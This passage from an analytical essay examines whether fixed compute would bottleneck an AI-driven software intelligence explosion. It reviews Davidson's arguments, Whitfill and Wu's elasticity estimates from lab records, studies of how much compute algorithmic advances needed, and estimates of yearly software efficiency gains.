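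Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, equivalent to a σ between 0.83 and 1. He recognised that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thought this position deserved more exploration. Nobody has observed research with close to unlimited labour, so his judgement about the maximum speed is an informed guess.

Davidson also thought that, within his range, compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. This seems too optimistic at the lower end. When labour has grown a thousandfold, research is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, already a large gap. If the calculation for unlimited researchers is repeated with the speed-up capped at 32, software improves about 70-fold in the first year. That would be extraordinary, but it is far below the 100,000-fold gain he requires for an explosion.

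### Experiments may not be fixed

Some of Davidson's replies do not need a higher σ. They deny that the formula, with K held constant, describes the situation at all.

His most important point is that the scarce input is experiments, and better software reduces the compute needed for each experiment on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during the loop. In the production function, doubling both K and L doubles research output, whatever σ is. If the compute needed per experiment fell exactly as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, fixed compute would no longer affect the threshold for an explosion, which would return to r = 1.

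The compute needed per experiment could also fall more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher. With σ below 1, the slower-growing input limits growth in the long run. If each doubling in the number of AI researchers came with only 41 percent more experiments, r would have to exceed 2. This condition is still much easier to meet than the one for a fixed K, which no positive β can satisfy in the long run.

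Davidson anticipated the reply that labs need experiments close in size to their largest training runs. If each experiment has to use 1 percent of a lab's compute, for example, better algorithms make the model in each experiment more capable but do not let the lab run more experiments.

He rejected this for two reasons. Researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the lab's compute. And the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were a serious bottleneck, he argued, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

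A commenter on the Forethought post suggested that the number of experiments per company might not have changed as spending on models grew. A company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million could still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its largest run. Davidson thought companies had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident.

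Another objection is that economic estimates of σ describe what happens when a firm has more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. Davidson cited a survey, then forthcoming, in which the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. With σ at 0.7 and α at 0.5, no amount of labour produces a sixfold gain under the formula.

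Eight guesses are not much evidence, but a large effect is plausible because better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Learning twice as much per experiment has the same effect as doubling K, so it also doubles the ceiling. Davidson counted this as a reason to raise ρ, but it is more naturally a reason to doubt that K is fixed. There must be some limit to what anyone can learn from one training run, though it is unclear where that limit is.

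Davidson's remaining objections are to the formula's shape. Studies of σ often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Economists like this production function partly because it is mathematically convenient. These are equally good reasons to distrust a precise ceiling of 5 and a ceiling of 32.

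He borrowed a thought experiment, probably from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, to show that fixed compute does not cap the speed-up in the limit. Infinitely many AI researchers could do all the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so run experiments without any experimental compute. As Davidson said, this is not feasible. The AI researchers run on chips, and would use far more compute to think through the arithmetic than a chip needs to do it directly.

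He also suggested that AI may improve by several routes, such as more careful experiments, better training data and better software around existing models. The formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input. If labs can choose between routes, a compute shortage would have to block all of them to stop the loop. This is a fair criticism, although a route that needs little compute may also run out of easy gains sooner.

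### Compute has already outgrown labour

A commenter on the Forethought post objected to this argument using the history of AI. They estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four, or perhaps two after allowing for duplicated work. The commenter argued that if the inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck during such a large shift. Companies should also have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which did not seem to be happening.

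On the lower estimate for labour, compute per unit of labour rose about a millionfold over 13 years. If σ was 0.7 throughout and the weights are equal today, the formula puts compute's weight at the start of that period at 99.7 percent. Doubling the number of researchers would then have raised research output by well under 1 percent. Yet this was the time of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, and good researchers surely contributed more than that. Even with ρ at −0.2, compute's weight would have been about 94 percent.

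Another participant replied that chips had also become enormously cheaper relative to wages, so the ratio would have changed at almost any σ, and that the size of the change for a given change in price is what matters. That point about the ratio is fair, but it does not explain why compute's share of spending did not fall. Someone defending a low σ could also argue that better tools had made each researcher more productive, so that effective labour kept up with compute, but the tools would have had to raise productivity by an extraordinary amount to close a millionfold gap.

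Davidson found the objection "pretty compelling" against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments. He guessed that their number had fallen slightly over the decade while effective labour had grown perhaps tenfold. That change is compatible with a σ near 0.7. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to labour, but extra researchers would still be useful. Whitfill and Wu later found a similar split in labs' records, with σ at 2.58 when they counted compute and about zero when they counted near-frontier experiments.

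The commenter also made an argument that applies to both versions. A company with OpenAI's resources might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one. If so, staff who were better than OpenAI's by a similar margin should presumably make research much faster, unless the returns to talent happen to run out at about the level of today's researchers.

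The formula implies this kind of asymmetry. At σ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research about 27 times slower, but raising it a hundredfold makes research only 3.7 times faster. Davidson replied that some evidence suggests we are near such a turning point, since researchers at real labs say they want more compute, whereas the slow company's staff would have little use for it. Still, he thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, because even slow researchers could use extra chips to search automatically through many model designs.

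Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and said it was hard to know whether he disagreed with Epoch's researchers about the overall conclusion. Most of that range is compatible with calling an explosion unlikely. They disagree more clearly about how soon compute would start to slow self-improvement, which depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

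## Attempts to measure whether researchers can replace compute

Erdil and Barnett took their value of σ from manufacturing, and Davidson, writing for Forethought, replaced it with his own judgement. Others had assumed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, set σ to 1 in its main model and estimated it only as a sensitivity check. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from the records of leading AI companies. They found that researchers can replace compute easily if compute is counted one way, but not at all if it is counted another way.

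Both authors work outside Epoch but have close ties to it. Whitfill wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) with Ho, and Wu wrote *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) with Jean-Stanislas Denain, both for Epoch's newsletter. Trammell commented on Whitfill and Wu's paper, and much of its data comes from Epoch.

### How prices can reveal σ

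Because σ governs how a cost-conscious company changes its compute per employee when relative prices change, past prices and purchases can reveal it. Whitfill and Wu used this equation, derived from the production function given earlier:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily labs can substitute between research compute and staff. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee stays the same at σ = 0, rises by about 60 percent at σ = 0.7 and doubles at σ = 1.

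Budgets are a quick way to check whether σ is above or below 1. As compute gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if σ is above 1, because companies buy so much more of it, and shrinks if σ is below 1.

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those ranges add up to 25 company-years, although the reported sample for the main regressions is 27 observations. Each company has its own constant, so the estimates depend on changes within each company over time.

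| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Training compute | Epoch's database of notable models | In a year with no major release, training compute matches the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every company and year |
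| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Salary is a constant 40 percent of total pay |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using | Rental rates match what companies really pay |

### Why the unit reverses the answer

When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for their doubts about the data. The larger error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

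They then considered that a larger frontier model may need larger experiments. In this version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this change, σ was estimated at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 with the wider allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The top of the wider interval is about 0.7, so the manufacturing figure falls just inside it.

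With equal weights on compute and labour, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes research about 35 times faster if σ = 2.58, but no faster if σ = 0.

A hypothetical company shows how this happens. Over several years, its wages stay level, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and it buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in raw units of compute, σ is 2, because a 10-fold fall in price accompanied a 100-fold rise in quantity per employee. But suppose its largest training run also grew 100-fold. Each near-frontier experiment now costs 10 times as much, and the company can run only as many per employee as before. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because the quantity per employee did not change when the price rose.

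Both calculations use the same spending data. The company spends a larger share of its budget on compute, either because compute is cheap and useful or because the company needs experiments that keep getting more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu thought the raw-compute version had somewhat better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The drop is evidence against the raw-compute version, but it is not decisive, because adding a variable can also make a faulty regression worse.

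In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so in the frontier version each company's number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The authors warned that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". If σ were zero, a company with a fixed number of experiments would have no reason to hire more researchers. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites their figures showing that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Either most of the new staff were not researchers, or the number of experiments grew, or σ is above zero.

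### How sturdy the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu reran the regressions on parts of the data and with different methods. The table gives the wider standard errors in brackets, except in the last row, for which the paper gives only the ordinary ones.

| Test | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
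| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The authors described the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. Taken at face value, 0.89 would mean that even raw compute is a weak complement to labour.

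That figure is probably unreliable. In a discussion of an early version, Whitfill obtained the same number by assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, which makes research compute effectively cheaper. He applied this gain only to the price side. But if better algorithms let each chip do more research, companies have also acquired more effective compute per employee than the raw count suggests. Including the gain on both sides gives a σ of very roughly 1.5. The budget check also implies a σ above 1, because compute's share of spending rose while its effective price fell. The raw-compute result therefore probably still holds, although the estimate is lower.

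A bigger worry is that the price of compute may not have caused the change in the mix of researchers and compute. Chips got cheaper during the same years that companies discovered how capable larger models could be and investors offered money to build them. Companies might have bought far more compute even if its price had stayed the same, in which case the regression estimate would wrongly include that increase as an effect of price.

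The standard remedy is to use an instrument, a variable that affects the mix of researchers and compute only through their relative prices. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers, and the estimates barely changed. But local wages also tend to rise over time, so they do little to separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of growing demand for them. In the frontier version, the instrument is also borderline weak, with a test statistic of 9.9 against a customary minimum of 10.

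The data cover only four companies, and most of the observations come from DeepMind and OpenAI. Ordinary standard errors tend to be too small with so few independent groups, so narrow standard errors here deserve little trust.

### What companies really paid

The method needs the prices that companies faced when they made their decisions, and critics of the draft doubted that rental rates and salaries were those prices. For example, Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic as part of a partnership, so Anthropic may not have bought its compute at market rates. Large buyers may also get discounts. For a fast-growing company, the main burden of hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new people, which salaries don't reflect.

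Equity pay is another problem. If it rose faster than salaries, labour costs rose more than the wage series shows. The change in relative prices was then larger, and the raw-compute estimate of σ is too high. This is still hard to check from public data. Epoch AI included stock-based pay in a 2026 breakdown of company spending but could not separate out Anthropic's staffing costs.

One critic tested the assumption that companies minimise costs. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as productive, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as productive. By that guess, labour matters about two and a half times as much as compute at the margin, and a company minimising its costs would spend on the two in that ratio. But he thought Anthropic spent only 28 cents on wages for each dollar of research compute, a ninefold mismatch. Whitfill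 replied that the best available figures, for OpenAI in 2024, were closer to 70 cents. That reduces the mismatch to about three and a half times, which is still large but depends on the critic's guesses about productivity.

The compute data have a similar problem. Another critic calculated that the paper's method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill pointed out that understating compute by the same factor every year would not affect σ, because the constant in the regression would absorb the error.

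It is not known whether the factor is constant. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies, over periods of about a year. At OpenAI, the rest of the research and development compute therefore cost about nine times as much as final training. The 2025 paper had assumed that research compute was a third of training compute.

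The two ratios are not quite comparable, because Denain and Wu counted synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, and measured dollars instead of calculations. Still, the companies differ enough that a single ratio for every company and year is hard to believe. The raw-compute estimate of σ is too low if the share of compute used for experiments rose as compute got cheaper, and too high if that share fell.

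### From human researchers to AI

Even a perfect estimate of σ from these records would describe human researchers while compute was becoming plentiful. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. In a software-only loop, the plentiful input would be AI labour.

σ may also change along the way. The raw-compute estimate is lower for the years from 2020, at 1.49, although the errors are too large to establish a decline. Whitfill suggested that if σ does fall over time, progress might explode for a while and then fizzle once σ drops below 1.

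The regressions treat all researchers as identical, so they can't test Davidson's objection that AI researchers may be faster and smarter than human ones. In the frontier version, x would rise if researchers were better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu held x fixed, in effect assuming that AI researchers will be no better at this than people.

The frontier result reflects a period when near-frontier experiments needed more and more compute because training runs kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth would soon end. If a company also stopped making its models more capable for a while, better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson argues. The historical estimate may therefore exaggerate how scarce experiments would become.

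### Evidence from 2026

Later work has not narrowed the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose nine authors include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and offers no new estimate of σ. It says the open question is whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, the assumption on which the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 differ.

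Like Ho and Whitfill, the nine economists would like randomised experiments, but they would vary labour as well as compute. Such experiments would avoid most of the problems with prices but would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would cost less and would also test the kind of labour that matters for the self-improvement loop.

Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey could detect a σ near zero, but probably not much else. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises output by 38 percent at σ = 0.7, 41 percent at σ = 1 and 47 percent at σ = 2.58, and no manager can estimate progress that finely. The differences would be much larger for a hundredfold increase in researchers, which would multiply output by about 4, 10 and 35 respectively, but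 no manager has experienced such an increase.

Interviews with AI researchers give a rough idea of what they might answer. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mainly found that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that abundant AI labour could get much more out of that compute through better experimental design and smaller runs. Overall progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. If those figures are ceilings and labour and compute have equal weights, they correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.8, far from both 2025 estimates.

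## Evidence that new algorithms need large experiments

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about σ depending on whether they assumed that research needs bigger experiments as frontier models get bigger. Nobody knows whether it does, and regressions on four companies' records are only indirect evidence. A more direct method is to look at how much compute it took to develop each of the algorithms that made language models more efficient.

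Henry Josephson (2025) described work by a team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. He concluded that the largest algorithmic advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". If he is right, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find more advances of that size.

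### How the Chicago team sorted algorithms

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), the preprint behind the post, compares each new algorithm with the one it replaced, at a lower and a higher level of compute. An advance counts as compute-independent if it helped about equally at both levels, and as compute-dependent if it helped a lot at the higher level but helped little, or even did harm, at the lower one.

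Their measure was compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old algorithm needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain of 2 means the new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the compute. Most of the estimates come from the papers that introduced the algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it does | Estimated gain | Compute-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all parts of a text to one another at once | 20–50× | Yes |
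| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of a large model for each piece of text | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Relates each piece of text to only some of the others | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model generates text | 1× in training, 12× faster generation | Yes |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | 1.67× | No |
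| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | 1×, but 2–4× faster in practice | No |

The team sorted the algorithms mainly by reading the literature. They followed well-documented model families, such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, assuming that training data changed less within a family than between families. If an algorithm appeared only in the largest models, they took that as a sign of compute-dependence. They also used technical arguments and earlier studies, including one that found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

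This procedure is fairly loose. Multi-query attention, for example, saves memory in a model of any size, but few people needed the saving until models became large.

Josephson put the compute-dependent share of all the gains at "perhaps ~99%", which seems too high. Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes sense to measure each one's share in orders of magnitude. On the team's own estimates, the compute-dependent share is then between 73 and 89 percent, depending on which end of each range one uses and whether one counts FlashAttention's practical speed-up.

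The list also consists of famous algorithms, which tend to have large effects. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times compound to more than a tenfold improvement, but probably none of them would appear on a list like this.

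### The small-scale tests

The team also trained small versions of GPT-2 with some of these algorithms added, at sizes of about 50 million and about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain by how many steps a modified model took to match the unmodified model's final error.

| Algorithm | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
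|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one, as the team expected. But the team did not test mixture of experts or the switch to the Transformer, which account for most of the estimated gains. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent algorithms also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it is doubtful that they meet the team's definition of compute-independent.

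Some of the published numbers conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower error than the unmodified model (3.42 against 3.54). By the team's rule, its gain should then be at least 1, but the table lists 0.96. If the error figures are right, sparse attention improved with scale more than the table shows. Either way, two small models are a weak basis for conclusions about runs that use several hundred thousand times as much compute.

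### What "needs compute" can mean

Josephson's conclusion combines claims that have different consequences for the feedback loop:

- **Discovery:** researchers need large experiments to come up with the idea or see any sign that it works.
- **Confirmation:** a lab needs large experiments to check that an idea which worked in a small model also works in a big one.
- **Pay-off:** the idea brings little benefit until someone trains a large model with it.

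If discovering new algorithms takes large experiments, most of a lab's new AI researchers would be waiting for chips. If only confirming that the algorithms work takes large experiments, the researchers could invent and screen ideas with small ones, and compute would limit how many of the best ideas the lab could test properly. If only the benefits depend on scale, a fixed stock of chips is much less of an obstacle, provided it is already large enough for them to appear.

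The Chicago team defines compute-dependent advances by their benefits and, to some extent, by what it takes to confirm them. Sanderson and colleagues write that people may often first identify such advances in small experiments, so the sorting doesn't fully support Josephson's phrase "to develop and validate."

The Transformer is the clearest example. The estimated gain of 20 to 50 times comes from its inventors' translation experiments in 2017. A Transformer that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to train did at least as well as an older model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a bigger Transformer matched a group of older models that took about 50 times as much compute. These runs were tiny by today's standards, so the inventors did not need a large experiment to see a very large gain, though the Transformer may well have become more valuable with scale.

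Multi-query attention is similar. In 2019, its inventor measured a twelvefold speed-up in text generation on a small translation model. Engineers can also calculate from its design how much memory it will save in a larger model, without training one.

### How much compute discoveries took

Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, Erdil's co-author) examined discovery more systematically in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments took in the papers that introduced those innovations.

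The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that many labs were using in 2024, could do that many operations in about half a day at full speed. According to Barnett's figures, frontier training runs in 2025 took at least 250,000 times as many.

About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide. University researchers produced several of them, including FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used training method. Nine took a negligible number of operations because they do the same calculation more efficiently. Nobody has to train a large model to check that the results are as good, although engineers may need many chips to check that these methods run properly.

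Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute for frontier training runs grew faster, at 4- to 5-fold a year according to an Epoch estimate cited by Sanderson and colleagues. Relative to the largest runs, the experiments in these papers have therefore shrunk by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. This gives some support to Davidson's view that researchers can learn from experiments that use a falling fraction of frontier compute.

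If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would need about a month, so a lab with 100,000 H100s could finish around 100 such projects a month. It could instead run 12,500 eight-chip projects at once. Either number would be generous for a human research staff, but with a million AI researchers, 80 would have to share each eight-chip project. Experiments that need little compute delay the compute bottleneck, but they do not remove it unless the compute needed per experiment keeps falling as researchers multiply.

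Barnett's totals cover only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each idea built on, later work that confirmed it at larger scale, and unpublished findings from the leading closed labs. He points out that the totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed, because people with less compute would have used it more carefully.

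So the study is good evidence against the claim that discovery has usually needed frontier-scale compute. It says much less about confirmation.

### What labs spend on confirmation

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described the usual process in a February 2025 podcast that Sanderson and colleagues quote. Researchers look at many ideas, "winnowing ones that seem to work well at small scale", then try the survivors at medium scale and bring them into larger experiments before settling on the final recipe. Dean did not say how many ideas fail at the larger scales, but there would be little reason to run the intermediate stages if small runs were a reliable guide to large ones. He also hoped that automated search could do all this 100 times faster, so he evidently did not think compute was the only constraint.

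OpenAI's budget gives a rough idea of what experiments cost. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute for its customers. Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6 percent for final training runs, which produced the released models, comes from this estimate.

The exact share of compute spending that went to final training runs is uncertain. Press reports put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure, which brought the total to $5 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would take about 12 percent of the total. The largest final run was GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated its cost from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165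 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip). Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have taken less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Epoch AI summarised the finding by saying that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. This is slightly oversimplified, because experiments were not the only other expense and the accounts do not give the size of each experiment. The same money could buy a few runs close to the frontier or many thousands of small ones, and the two cases would have very different implications for AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips.

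Denain and Wu suggested comparing leading companies with those that follow them. If the leaders use so much compute on experiments because they have to find out which ideas work at scale, followers should be able to copy the answers and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's share is higher, which seems to fit, but it falls to about 12 percent without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu reasonably concluded that estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, do not settle the question.

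The budgets better show how much compute a lab could free up for experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, it could have increased the rest of its research and development compute by only 11 percent, or by about 50 percent if it had also stopped serving customers. Anthropic seems to have had little more to spare in 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it to serve customers. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab can run many more experiments only if each one uses less compute.

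Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion also expect experiments to need a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically, projects that the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026) adds in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute, since an untested idea is worth little. A large compute budget could therefore mean either that research has always needed big experiments or that AI has recently given the company many more ideas to test.

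### How far small runs can stand in for large ones

Confirming that a new algorithm works would take little compute if researchers could predict the results of large runs from small ones. They sometimes can, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But that forecast was for one established design. Choosing between designs is harder because their ranking may change with scale.

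Suppose a new algorithm has a gain of 0.5 at 10¹⁹ operations, meaning it needs twice as much compute as the old one, and its gain rises by 50 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. A lab that tests it only at 10¹⁹ will reject it, but one that also tests it at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ will measure gains of 0.75 and 1.1, and can extrapolate to a gain of nearly 6 at 10²⁵. The largest of these tests uses one ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁵ run.

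But the extrapolation is sensitive to errors. If the gain really rises by 30 percent each time, it will be only about 2.4 at 10²⁵. An error of this size would hardly affect the decision about an advance as large as the Transformer, but it could easily turn the benefit of one of Amodei's 1.2-times improvements into a loss. A lab that depends on many small improvements may therefore need larger experiments than a lab looking for a single big improvement.

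Josephson partly accepted the case for extrapolation. Replying to Davidson, he wrote that researchers can probably learn enough from experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s to identify promising compute-dependent ideas "without needing constant frontier runs". His point was that such experiments are small only by the standards of the leading labs. That is true and gives those labs an advantage over everyone else, but a software-only loop would begin inside one of them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run 1,000 experiments at once on 100 chips each, so Josephson's concession weakens the argument that a shortage of frontier-scale experiments would stop the loop early.

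### Large gains without larger training runs

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a company can gain while its access to chips is restricted. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Llama 3.1 405B, which performs similarly or slightly worse, took 30.8 million hours on H100s. Josephson attributes the difference to better algorithms, and notes that the most important of them, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale. DeepSeek therefore had too few chips to match its rivals' largest runs but enough to benefit from these algorithms. A leading lab whose stock of chips stopped growing would be in a better position than DeepSeek was. The comparison covers only final runs, so it does not show that DeepSeek needed little compute to find its improvements.

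The Chicago team studied pre-training, but much recent progress has come from elsewhere. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises internal figures that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan used them to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add without any improvement in pre-training. The figures are for finished models, though, and Anthropic may have run a great many experiments to find the methods that produced them.

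## Efficiency gains that appear only at large training scale

The Chicago team's work raised the worry that researchers need large experiments to find or confirm good algorithms. In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho adds that even if AI researchers could find every good idea with tiny experiments, many of the resulting efficiency gains might go only to labs that keep training larger models. Training runs could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips, so that source of progress would run out.

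### How fast software has been improving

Ho collected the published estimates for language models. Two come from teams he belonged to, one from Aaron Scher, and one from Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. All four estimates mostly reflect pre-training.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
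| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Scher's interval is 80 percent, and the others are 95 percent. Most are wide enough to include both slow and extremely fast progress.

Researchers have two main ways of making these estimates. In the first, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", they choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the compute fell. Each line has only a few models on it, so one unusual pair can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times.

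The second way is to fit one equation relating compute, capability and release date to all the models at once. This uses more data but relies on stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that this could have biased the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one ninth of the estimate.

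Both methods also count distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as software progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps other labs catch up but doesn't help the leading lab go further, which a self-improvement loop would have to do.

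Ho still thinks that software has been improving severalfold each year, because different methods agree on that much. His comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. After allowing for post-training, his best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

He then noticed that this guess was hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs had changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look fairly similar in design, but they came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the later model's software about a million times more efficient. He suggested that better data explains part of the gain, and that a few algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew.

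### The comparison of old and new models

A 2024 estimate by Ho's team implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by training old and new designs side by side.

They first replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the components mattered little. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a better position for the normalisation step each gave a gain of 1.87 times, and rotary position embedding gave 1.44 times. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 5 percent.

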